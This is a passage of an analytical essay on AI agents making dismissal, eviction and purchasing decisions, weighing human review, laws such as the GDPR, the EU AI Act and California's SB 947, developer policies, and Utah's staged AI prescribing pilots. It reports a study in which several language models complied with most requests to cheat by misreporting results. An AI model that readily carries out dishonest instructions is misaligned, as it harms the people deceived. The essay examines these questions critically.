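The first study had 597 participants. A second, with 801, let people choose whether to delegate, and those who did behaved almost identically to participants in the first. Köbis and colleagues had predicted less honesty with the examples and the dial, but they had not expected the fall in honesty among people who gave explicit rules. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can go on feeling honest because they never have to state the lie.

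Similarly, a shop owner might tell an agent to cut the wage bill by a tenth, and the agent might pick out the worker who is often ill, even though the owner never asked it to.

However, the dial result may not carry over to agents that take written instructions. When 390 people gave instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for cheating, roughly as many as with explicit rules. They asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked other people. The stakes in all of this were also only a few cents, far smaller than somebody's job.

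When participants told other people to cheat on every roll, many refused, although they would have earned more by obeying. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced compliance the most. These models are old, and current ones may refuse more often.

Human reluctance protects workers. A director who wants to get rid of a union organiser usually needs somebody in personnel to find a pretext, and that person may balk, whereas an obliging agent will find one. If the director then approves the agent's recommendation, the approval adds no protection, because the director wanted that answer from the start. Similarly, the staff at Luna's shop hinted at the answer and then approved it. The reviewer therefore has to be somebody other than the person who instructed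 the agent.

### Approval in American workplaces

Many managers say they already consult AI about dismissals. Resume Builder, a careers website, surveyed 1,342 American managers in June 2025. Among those who used AI to manage staff, 64% said they used it in decisions about dismissals, and more than one in five said they often let it make final decisions without human input.

These figures deserve some suspicion because Resume Builder earns its money from anxious jobseekers and publishes surveys that get it into the news. It questioned an online panel, and "using AI" for a termination could mean anything from asking whom to dismiss to asking for help wording a letter. The survey is decent evidence that the practice exists, but not of how common it is.

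Employers can dismiss workers under attendance point systems without any AI. Under a "no-fault" system, which many American warehouses and shops use, a worker gets a point for each absence or late arrival, often regardless of the reason, and faces dismissal at a set total. If software adds up the points and triggers the dismissal, the last human decision was to set that total, long before and without any particular worker in mind.

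The New York Times reported in 2021 that Amazon workers with medical problems and other crises had lost their jobs after attendance software mistakenly marked them as no-shows. A phone call would have exposed many of these errors. Even a hurried human reviewer is therefore better than an automated attendance count that nobody checks, and an agent that asked the worker before acting would also be an improvement.

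### The case for a human decision

The discussion so far has been about approval as a way to catch mistakes. People who would never let an agent decide want a human involved for another reason, which would still hold if the agent made no mistakes.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should themselves be open to judgment, by the same process and with the same effects. A juror who convicts a neighbour could one day be the defendant. On their view, this power is tolerable because equals take turns holding it over one another. A machine can't take its turn at being judged, because it can't go to prison or lose its home, so it judges from outside the community however accurate it is.

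The argument applies fairly well to a shop. A supervisor who dismisses a cashier for lateness also has a boss, pays rent and relies on a bus that sometimes doesn't come. An owner might replace Luna with another model, but Luna has no family to tell about losing the job.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that mercy is possible because the person deciding could change places with the person judged, and that it is impossible to automate "even in principle". On their view, mercy comes from someone who knows what the rule allows, could insist on it, and holds back because they might need the same kindness. A developer could train an agent to excuse a third of late arrivals, but that leniency would not be mercy. Luna had lost track of the rule when it let late arrivals pass, so it was not forgiving them.

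A strict demand for reversible roles would also rule out many of the humans who make these decisions now, because a company's owner can't be dismissed from it and many landlords will never rent again. Supporters can answer that owners and landlords could have been workers and tenants, but that is a weaker kind of equality than the one between jurors. Changing places may also matter only because it produces things like restraint and sympathy. If an agent showed more of both than the average supervisor, its inability to lose a job would be a strange reason to prefer the supervisor.

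Another version rests on answerability. When a family loses its home because of a decision, somebody should have to give reasons for it, face the family and bear the consequences if it was wrong. This version avoids the problem about owners, because an owner can answer for a dismissal without being open to one. It also requires less, since a manager can answer for a subordinate's decision, and so perhaps for an agent's, as long as the manager understands the decision well enough to defend it and has the power to reverse it. Ibrahim Diallo's managers neither understood his dismissal nor had the power to reverse it, so their sympathy did little to help him.

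### Objections to a right to a human decision

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considered four possible grounds for a legal right to a human decision when the state gives or takes something: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the reasoning, and the wider effects on society. He concluded that none of them justifies such a right in general.

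On accuracy, he cites Flint, Michigan, which had defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city dropped a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding them, went back to human judgement, and found far fewer. He also doubts that an individual right does much against powerful institutions, because the people who most need it are the least able to insist on it. For example, a cashier who can't afford a month without pay is unlikely to demand a hearing from an employer who might still relent.

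Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, one that rests on sound data, meets professional standards and can be challenged in court. He also noted that there was not yet strong evidence of automation bias with machine learning. There is more evidence now, and it suggests that human reviewers are a weaker safeguard and that the machines they are supposed to check are therefore more dangerous.

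His argument gives only limited support to letting agents dismiss staff. He was writing about predictions from large sets of past cases, and he said that machines were unsuitable, then and for the foreseeable future, for decisions with an ethical element. Calculating someone's benefit may not involve such an element, but deciding whether to excuse a fifth late arrival because of a sick parent plainly does. Language models can discuss that excuse fluently, unlike the tools of 2020, but this doesn't show that they weigh it well.

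In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the European version of this right "has failed on all counts", from accuracy to dignity. He would still involve humans, but before, after and "above" the individual decision, for instance in framing how a system decides and in contesting its decisions.

### What the dispute means for a threshold

The disagreement matters most once agents are good. Suppose an agent is right about 95 of 100 dismissals, and its reviewer stops half of the wrong ones but also rejects a fifth of the right ones. By the earlier figures, a justified dismissal gains 1,500 and a wrongful one loses 15,000, so the agent alone is worth 95 × 1,500 − 5 × 15,000 = 67,500. With the reviewer it is worth 76 × 1,500 − 2.5 × 15,000 = 76,500. The reviewer therefore adds 90 per case, which is less than the 300 a review costs.

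If approval is only a means to better results, the employer should drop this reviewer or find a better one. Anyone who thinks the employer owes the worker a human decision would keep a human in charge and accept the 300 as a consequence of treating people properly. They would also have to reject the reviewer who signs without reading, since the machine is still making the decision.

With an agent that is right only 80% of the time, the same reviewer would let through 64 justified dismissals and ten wrongful ones, for a total of 96,000 − 150,000 = −54,000 before the cost of the reviews. Dismissing nobody would be better. A mediocre reviewer can't make up for a poor agent, so an employer can't accept a less reliable agent just because a human signs off. The agent and the reviewer together have to pass the threshold.

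Testing a manager and an agent together gets harder as the agent improves. A manager who reviews 50 recommendations a year from an agent that is right 98% of the time will see about one mistake. The employer can't tell from her record whether she would catch it, and after a year of sound advice she may have stopped checking. To test her, the employer would have to include invented cases with known mistakes, and cancel any dismissal she approved before the worker heard about it.

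On the "never" view, no score on such a test is enough to let an agent decide, and a threshold matters only for whether it may recommend. On the answerability view, an agent could in time be allowed to decide, provided that a named person understood its decisions and could reverse them. For Huq, where machines are suitable at all, whether an agent may decide depends almost entirely on whether it meets the threshold.

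The timing of human involvement matters on any of these views. Someone who loses a benefit by mistake can often recover the missed payments on appeal, but few workers who win a case get their old job back and keep it. A person who hears the worker after the dismissal, however fair and powerful, is too late to restore most of the loss. Uber's fourth driver had a conversation before the account was closed, and an employer could offer everyone the same in about an hour each.

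## What laws and AI developers' rules require

Most laws on automated decisions require a human to take part in the decision or to explain it afterwards. These laws apply because the decision concerns somebody's job, benefits or credit. Their requirements are much the same for an agent with an excellent record as for one that nobody has tested.

Legislators have mostly sorted decisions by subject. A rule could also sort them by whether anyone can reverse them, or by what the system has proved it can do. Premise 2 relies on these last two criteria, since it holds that the harder a decision is to undo, the more reliable an agent must prove to be.

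### The EU's general rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

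A dismissal clearly has such effects, unlike an order for candles. It doesn't matter whether the decision can be reversed, so withholding a benefit that the office could repay next week counts as much as a lost job. Accuracy doesn't matter either, so an agent that was right 99.9% of the time would still need an exception.

Employers can rarely use those exceptions for dismissals. European regulators doubt that an employee can freely consent to anything the boss proposes, and a firm with managers can hardly argue that it needs software to dismiss people on its own. The practical way out is to add a human, and after the Uber ruling that person has to contribute something. (The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22, but member states' first draft compromise left the change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a digital rights group's commentary.)

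Britain has replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. The new articles let organisations automate most decisions with significant effects, provided they tell the person affected, hear any objection and offer human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, so they would probably still apply to an agent that dismissed people for sickness absence.

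A British employer who used this freedom to let a machine dismiss staff could still lose at a tribunal. Under ordinary employment law, an employer is expected to investigate and hear the employee's side before dismissing them for misconduct, whether a person or a machine decides. Most AI laws don't require such a hearing. But the employment law protection generally covers only employees with two years' service, a period due to fall to six months in January 2027. Someone who had worked 23 shifts would not qualify under either period.

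### The AI Act's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act sorts systems by their intended use. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, and ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* summarises the employment entries as recruitment, selection, promotion, contract termination, task allocation and performance monitoring. Another entry covers essential services, including systems that decide whether to grant or withdraw public benefits and systems that score creditworthiness. The list doesn't include stock orders or shop prices, nor does it name tenant screening by private landlords, although a credit score that a landlord uses may fall under the credit entry.

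Companies that supply or use a high-risk system have to keep logs, tell workers before using it on them, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to overrule it. The Act also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the supplier must state in the instructions. Of all the requirements in the main laws, this comes closest to demanding proven capability, but it sets no minimum figure and requires no comparison with human managers. Nothing in the text clearly stops a supplier from calling 85% accuracy appropriate, even though that is below the 91% threshold in the earlier dismissal example.

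Article 7 of the Act requires the Commission to weigh how easily somebody could correct or reverse the outcome when it considers adding a use to the list. The Act does not apply this test to individual decisions. Under the same article, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible, so EU law has adopted something like premise 1 by definition. This shows that legislators found the premise plausible, but it isn't evidence that the premise is true. The definition probably overstates how permanent some mistakes are, such as a wrongly stopped benefit that the office repays within days.

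The duties for these uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms the new date. A system already on the market by the new date is largely exempt unless its design later changes significantly.

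That exemption suits traditional recruitment software better than agents. A regulator might treat each replacement of the model behind Luna as a significant change, or it might not if the software around the model stayed the same.

The Act may also impose duties that small employers don't expect. Under Article 25, someone who puts a general-purpose AI system to a high-risk use can become its legal "provider", with the duties of a manufacturer. A café owner who told an ordinary office agent to decide which barista to dismiss might therefore have to document and test it as if they were selling it.

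### A human decision for platform workers

The strictest rule applies to people who work through apps. Under Article 10 of the EU's Platform Work Directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exception for consent or contracts. It also applies however accurate the AI system is, so it comes close to the position that AI should never make these decisions.

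The directive is also unusually specific about the people who oversee the software. Platforms must have enough of them, give them the training and authority to override it, and not punish them for doing so. Workers must get written reasons for a suspension or termination by the day it takes effect. If they ask for a review, the platform has two weeks to answer. These rules cover most of what a reviewer needs, but the worker's right to be heard still comes mainly after the decision.

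Treating suspension like termination can make sense even if the point is reversibility. A platform can switch an account back on in seconds, but a suspended courier usually earns nothing, unlike an employee suspended on full pay, and may miss the rent before anyone restores the account.

Platforms may still use software to set fares and assign rides. They must disclose how these systems work and evaluate their effects at least every two years, so a worker whose hourly pay has just fallen could wait up to two years for the next evaluation.

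EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law, and only four did so in time, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026). The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) groups with those three. Germany had not published a draft by late September, according to *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (Eurofound, 2026).

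The delay affects many people. Simet and Bacciarelli estimate that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. A directive normally binds governments, so a courier in Berlin can't enforce it directly against a private company. Until Germany passes its law, that courier has to rely mainly on Article 22.

### California's "No Robo Bosses" law

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the first "No Robo Bosses" bill in October 2025, objecting to its "overly broad restrictions", as quoted by the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, tried again with SB 947, which passed the Assembly 53 to 14 and the Senate 28 to 10, according to a press release from his office. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it was one of nine union-backed AI bills, seven of which became law, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026).

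The law takes effect on 1 July 2027. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system for a disciplinary or termination decision. If an employer relies "primarily" on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the result. The employer may not use the result if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it misleading. The employer must also give the employee a separate written notice that a system was the main basis for the decision, with a contact's name or number. The employee can ask for a description of the personal data the system used.

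The corroboration is the weak point because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the recommendation instead of personnel files, managers' evaluations or witness interviews. If the clock was wrong, checking an attendance log against itself will not reveal the error. The law does not require anyone to ask the employee, who is the person most likely to know about the error.

The definition of an automated system may also exclude crude software. It covers processes derived from AI, statistical modelling or data analytics, but not calculators, databases or tools that manage identity and access. A program that only adds up attendance points might count as a calculator, and the system that locked Ibrahim Diallo out of his building might count as access management. Luna's recommendation would clearly be covered, so an employer could face stricter duties for using an agent that can read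 a sick note than for using a program that only adds up points.

Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that the legislature narrowed the bill. Earlier versions protected "workers" and covered account deactivation, while the final version mostly uses the term "employees" and covers discipline and termination. It therefore probably doesn't cover drivers whom the law classes as independent contractors. The legislature also removed a provision that let workers sue for damages, leaving enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

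The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review costs $300, as in the earlier example, an employer saves money on average by skipping it unless the chance of a penalty is above 60%. If the state treated a missing review and a missing notice as separate violations, the penalty would be $1,000 and the break-even chance 30%. Most employers' chance of being inspected is far below either figure. A court case could cost an employer much more, but only if somebody brings one. The law also allows punitive damages, and once somebody shows that the employer used a system, the employer has to prove that it complied.

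Employers in California can usually dismiss someone without giving a reason, so SB 947 requires more of an employer who follows an agent's advice than of one who follows a hunch. People who want agents held to the same standard as humans can fairly call this inconsistent. Defenders of SB 947 can point out that one agent could repeat the same mistake at thousands of firms, which a single manager couldn't do.

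### Colorado and New York City

Colorado passed an AI law in 2024, but repealed it before it took effect and replaced it with a much narrower one, SB 26-189. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It applies when software "materially influences" a consequential decision. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists employment, housing, and financial and lending services among the areas covered.

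The three laws differ in how much a decision must depend on automation before they apply. If an agent recommends a dismissal, and a manager reads the file, speaks to the worker and agrees, Article 22 does not apply because the decision is not *solely* automated. SB 947 applies only if the manager relied *primarily* on the agent. Colorado's law probably applies, because a recommendation that started the process seems likely to have *materially* influenced the decision.

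Colorado's law requires companies to give notice, keep records and provide human review, as Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* explains. It no longer requires the impact assessments in the 2024 version, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Those assessments were the closest the law came to requiring companies to check whether their systems worked well, because they would have recorded how a company measured its system's performance and what limits it knew of.

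Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The law doesn't cover dismissals, and the auditor doesn't have to check whether a tool's results are correct. It has had little visible effect. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers in the city and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders can't tell because the law lets employers decide whether it applies to them.

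### Why an agent can't evict anyone alone

A landlord in England or almost anywhere in the United States needs a court order to remove a tenant who won't leave. Changing the locks without one is illegal, whether the landlord or an AI agent arranges it. This rule long predates AI, and it does more than any AI law to keep the final decision with a human. The judge is independent of the landlord, can refuse the order, and must give the tenant a chance to respond before losing the home. A dismissed worker normally sees a judge only after losing the job, if at all.

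An agent therefore has most of its power over homes before a court orders an eviction. In California, a landlord whose tenant owes rent can serve a notice giving the tenant three working days to pay or leave. An agent could send hundreds of these notices in a morning, and some tenants will leave immediately because they fear a court record, even if the agent has misread the ledger.

Court control is also weaker than it sounds, because many American tenants never appear at the hearing, and courts then usually rule for the landlord by default. An agent may have found the debt, written the notice and prepared the claim, and the judge may have seen only that work. The agent has not legally made the decision, but nobody has tested its version of the facts. A landlord who wanted a safeguard would have a person check every claim against the bank statement before filing, because a filing can harm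 the tenant even if the landlord withdraws it.

Landlords can screen tenants without going to court. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a voucher that paid part of her rent, applied for a flat in 2021. Software from SafeRent, a screening company, scored her 324 and recommended that the landlord decline her. She offered references showing that she had paid her rent on time for years, but the management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

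In *Louis v. SafeRent*, Louis and other rental applicants argued that SafeRent's tenant-screening score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic tenants because it relied on credit history and gave no weight to housing vouchers, which guaranteed much of the rent. SafeRent denied wrongdoing and settled for about $2.3 million in 2024. The settlement bars SafeRent for five years from scoring applicants with vouchers, or recommending whether to accept them, unless an independent expert has validated the score.

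The last condition is unusual because what the software may do depends on evidence that it works for the people it assesses. A settlement imposed it on one company, for one kind of applicant. Other applicants in the United States have weaker protection under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. A landlord who rejects them because of a screening report has to tell them, and they can then dispute mistakes. The screening company generally has 30 days to investigate, and by then the landlord will probably have rented the flat to someone else.

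### What AI developers allow

AI developers set their own rules for customers, and these can apply more widely than national law because a shop in any country has to accept them. Developers also group the uses their rules cover by subject.

Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy lists finance, employment and housing among high-risk uses. Customers who use its models for advice or decisions in these areas must have a qualified professional review the result before it becomes final, and must disclose the use of AI. OpenAI's October 2025 policy forbids automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including housing, employment, and financial activities and credit. Google's December 2024 policy forbids automated decisions made without human supervision if they seriously harm people's rights, and its examples include employment, finance and housing.

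All three companies therefore put finance in the same tier as jobs and homes, as Colorado does. This seems to count against requiring agents to manage money first, since none of the companies has set out an order in which agents handle finance before staff.

But Anthropic's examples of finance are investment advice, loan approvals and creditworthiness, which affect somebody else's money. A family refused a mortgage can lose a home, so that decision is much more like an eviction than a routine purchase. The lists don't mention a shopkeeper's agent buying inventory with the shopkeeper's own money. OpenAI's phrase "financial activities" might cover an owner's large investments, but routine purchases are hardly high-stakes. The shared tier is therefore weak evidence about the kind of money decisions that matter for premise 3.

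Developers handle purchases through product design. At its release in January 2025, OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator had to ask the user before placing an order. It was also trained to refuse to make bank transfers or decide on job applications. Anthropic's August 2025 browser extension asked before buying anything and avoided financial sites. Google announced a similar confirmation step for Chrome that December.

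Google has also published a payment protocol that lets a user approve a purchase in advance. The user signs an instruction with conditions such as a maximum price, and the agent may buy later without asking again. None of the three policies offers an equivalent for dismissals, such as permission to dismiss up to two people by Friday.

Developers let agents act more freely with money than with decisions about people's jobs and homes, because the user can consent to the financial risk and cap it. Under the rules, a good purchasing record doesn't give an agent authority over staff, and its dismissals would still need human review.

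Confirmation steps in consumer products don't apply to a company that builds its own agent on a developer's model. Anthropic's policy allowed Luna to order stock without asking for approval, but it had more rules about staff.

### Andon Market under these rules

Luna ran on Claude models, so Anthropic's policy applied to its work. Andon's staff reviewed the recommendation to dismiss the worker before acting on it, which is roughly what the policy requires. It is less clear that they were "qualified professionals", since running an AI company doesn't make anyone an expert in personnel matters. Anthropic also applies these requirements only to outputs that reach consumers, not to dealings between businesses. An employee is neither a consumer nor another business, so a company could argue that the review was optional.

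It is more doubtful that the hiring followed Anthropic's rules. Anthropic also requires agents that talk to the public to disclose that they are AI at the start of a conversation, and Luna did not always do this with applicants. If no human approved its job offers either, Andon may have broken both rules, unless Anthropic had agreed to different terms for the experiment.

SB 947 did not apply to the dismissal in August 2026, and it would have changed little if it had. The staff knew about the written warning and had the attendance record, which the law accepts as corroboration. Andon would have had to add a notice with a contact and a sentence about retaliation. The law would not have required anyone to ask the worker about Luna's remark not to worry too much about being late, although that remark was probably the worker's best defence.

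These rules also would not have stopped Andon from giving Luna authority over staff while the shop was losing money. California law covers how a company reaches decisions about staff and whether it discriminates. It lets employers judge whether their managers, human or AI, are competent.

### Guidance that uses reversibility

Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI, which IMDA published in January 2026, is the clearest official attempt to sort agents by whether their actions can be reversed. Under the framework, organisations should assess what could go wrong with an agent and how likely that is, using factors such as the area of use, what the agent can change, whether anyone can undo those changes, and how independently it works. They should then limit the agent's tools and access, and choose the points at which a human must approve its actions.

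The framework's examples of irreversible actions include permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments. If payments count as irreversible, Luna's order of 1,000 toilet seat covers needs approval just as a dismissal does, although the shop could resell the covers. However, the framework lets organisations set their own limits, such as requiring approval only for purchases above a certain amount.

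The opposite mistake, treating a dismissal as easily reversible, is more serious. Under the framework, reversibility depends on whether someone can undo what the agent did to a computer system. An agent that changes an employee's status from "active" to "inactive" has edited one field, which a colleague could change back in a second. By then, payroll may have stopped and the worker may have received the dismissal email. The framework would still cover most dismissals because it separately calls for approval of high-stakes actions, but that safeguard depends on the subject of the decision rather than its reversibility.

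IMDA also recognises that human approval can be weak, so it advises organisations to train the people who approve and to check regularly whether their oversight still works. SB 947 has no test of whether the human who corroborates a dismissal ever disagrees.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has no binding rules for agents. Its general 2023 framework for managing AI risk treats validity and reliability as the foundation of a trustworthy system, and advises stopping deployment if the risks become unacceptable. This is the closest to premise 2 of all the official texts here, but companies can ignore it without penalty.

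NIST's work on agents began mainly with security. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to protect agents from hijacking and how to undo unwanted actions. A paper the next month dealt with identifying agents and recording who had authorised them. Such a record would help a dismissed worker find out which person is responsible, though it would not make the dismissal fairer.

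### The rules side by side

None of these rules makes an agent's authority over staff depend on its record with money. In the table, "purchase" means an ordinary stock order with the owner's money. It doesn't include decisions about other people's loans, which several of the laws cover.

| Rule | What triggers it | For a dismissal | For a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with a significant effect on a person | A human who contributes, unless an exception applies | Nothing |
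| EU AI Act | Use on the high-risk list | From December 2027: oversight, logs, stated accuracy, notice to workers | Nothing |
| Platform Work Directive | Restricting or ending a platform worker's account or contract | A human decision and written reasons, once in national law | Nothing |
| California, SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal based mainly on an automated system | From July 2027: human corroboration and written notice | Nothing |
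| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Software that materially influences a listed decision | From January 2027, unless delayed: notice, records and human review | Nothing |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Listed subject, or a purchase in some consumer products | Human review, with gaps in scope | User's confirmation in those products |
| Singapore's framework (voluntary) | Stakes, reversibility and independence of the agent | Human approval | Human approval, possibly only above a set amount |

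## Widening an agent's authority in stages

Laws that require a human to take part in a decision give an agent no way to earn a larger role. Waiting for proof has a similar problem, because an agent that never handles a case builds no record. The usual answer to both is staged authority, where the employer lets the agent do more alone in stages as evidence of its reliability grows.

### From advice to sampled checks

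Applied to dismissals, the stages would be:

1. The agent records its advice, and a manager decides without seeing it.
2. The agent proposes, and nothing happens until a manager approves.
3. The agent acts, and a manager reviews every case afterwards.
4. The agent acts, and a manager checks a sample.

Stage 1 gives the cleanest comparison between agent and manager, since a manager who has seen the agent's advice may just follow it. But employers will be tempted to skip this stage because it saves nobody any work.

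Researchers have drawn up several scales of this kind. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Stage 2 roughly matches "approver", and stages 3 and 4 both fall under "observer". Feng and colleagues also suggest that an outside body issue certificates describing how an agent behaves. A shop owner could learn from such a certificate how much the agent does unasked, but not how often it is right.

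*Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a different kind of scale, on which a level 1 system does a single automated task and a level 2 system does a range of them. A landlord offered a "level 2" agent should therefore ask which scale the seller means. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* keeps an agent's level separate from its permission to take part in an action at all. A shop needs that separation because the same agent might order stock on its own but only make proposals about staff.

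*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, and it calls for stricter controls at higher levels. The four stages lighten human checks as the agent gains authority, so they fit that advice only if other controls, such as spending caps, logs and automatic stops, get tighter.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, proposed controls of this sort in 2023, when agents could do far less. Its seven practices start with checking that an agent suits its task and limiting what it can do, and end with making sure that somebody can interrupt it. Interruption works well against a run of bad stock orders, but an agent can dismiss someone with a single email before anybody has time to interrupt.

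*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that the risks to people grow as users give up more control, and that some human control should always remain. It opposes developing systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. A stage 4 agent that can only choose from a fixed list of actions is not fully autonomous in this sense, so the paper's conclusion doesn't rule it out. The paper's premise that risk grows as control is given up still applies each time an agent gains authority, which is a reason to require some evidence for each increase.

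### Utah's acne pilot

Since October 2026, an AI system from the company Nolla Health has been treating acne in Utah under a staged scheme. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the system can then prescribe treatment without an office visit. A Utah state office can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time to gather evidence on whether the rule should change.

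The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has adopted something very close to premise 2. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office becomes more reluctant to test a use of AI as the possible damage from a mistake grows and becomes harder to reverse. The office rules nothing out forever, but "the evidence we require rises with the risk."

According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians must independently approve every prescription from the AI system for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician checks a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a human. (ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026)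 gives daily reviews followed by weekly samples, but the state also describes weekly reviews and monthly samples.) To advance to each new stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the system and the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of creams and gels. It must stop or hand over to a person if the patient is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the system then loses its authority at once, so physicians again approve every prescription. The company's contract with the state, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for 12 months and forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service.

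The 95% bar is easier to meet than it sounds. Clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations, according to Nolla's figure in ASCO AI in Oncology. If the true rate is 96%, the system has about a 79% chance of reaching 95 agreements in 100 cases. If the true rate is 90%, the chance is about 6%. So the first stage will probably catch a system that is much worse than the company believes, but it can't distinguish a good system from a very good one.

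An older pilot in Utah, run by Doctronic, covers repeat prescriptions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Doctronic could originally apply to move to the next stage after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state now requires 250 for each group of drugs. A good record with one group therefore doesn't count towards another, even though the task is the same. Ordering stock and dismissing staff are much less alike, so there is more reason to assess an agent separately on each.

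### What would carry over to dismissals

An employer could copy the short list. The agent might be allowed to send reminders, offer a change of shift and issue a first warning, but not to dismiss anyone. It would have to hand over any case involving illness, pregnancy, a complaint about a manager or union activity. Utah also requires companies to treat a handover as the tool working correctly, and it writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by handing over fewer cases. An employer that praised its agent for resolving cases "without escalation" would be encouraging fewer handovers.

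The automatic return to full review would also carry over, as long as the employer kept enough managers to review decisions. A company that has let its personnel staff go can't return to stage 2 when its agent makes a terrible mistake.

Reviewing an AI's decisions after they take effect is a much weaker safeguard for dismissals than for prescriptions. If a physician finds a few days later that a patient got the wrong cream, she can tell the patient to stop using it, and that usually resolves the problem. If a manager finds a wrongful dismissal after the same delay, the worker has already told their family, may have lost a visa, and may not want to come back. The worker also didn't ask to be dismissed, while the patient asked for treatment and agreed to the AI's involvement.

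Agreement with humans is also a poorer standard in a workplace. Suppose managers are right about 85% of cases and an agent about 95%, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in

0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 81.5%

of cases. The agent would fail Utah's 95% test although it is right 95% of the time, because the managers' own mistakes count against it. Even a perfect agent would reach only 85%. A fairer comparison is with how often two managers agree with each other, which on the same assumptions is 74.5%. Slides from the State of Utah use this kind of comparison for Doctronic and report that clinicians agreed with its AI as often as with one another. Even this measure has a flaw for dismissals, since an agent that had learned the managers' prejudices would score higher than a fair one.

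The employer would also have to choose the right cases to count. If the test counted every worker every month, an agent that never recommended dismissal would agree with the managers nearly all the time, because most workers in most months shouldn't be dismissed. Luna would have scored well on that test while it was ignoring the late arrivals.

Nolla needs the state's approval to move its system to each new stage, and the state can end the pilot at any time. But no outside body licenses managers to dismiss people, so the employer would usually decide whether an agent moves up a stage, and would also save money if it did.

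### How many clean cases are enough

If an agent makes *n* decisions without an error, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*, provided that its errors are independent and the rate is small. An agent with error rate *e* gets *n* decisions right in a row with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 clean cases, for example, the error rate is probably below 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At best, Nolla's first 100 patients can show that serious harm is rarer than about 3%, and 500 would bring that limit down to 0.6%.

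In the table, the shop makes 20 money decisions a day and dismisses one person a year.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Time for money decisions | Time for dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | Under a day | 5 years |
| 9% | 32 | 2 days | 32 years |
| 2% | 149 | 8 days | 149 years |
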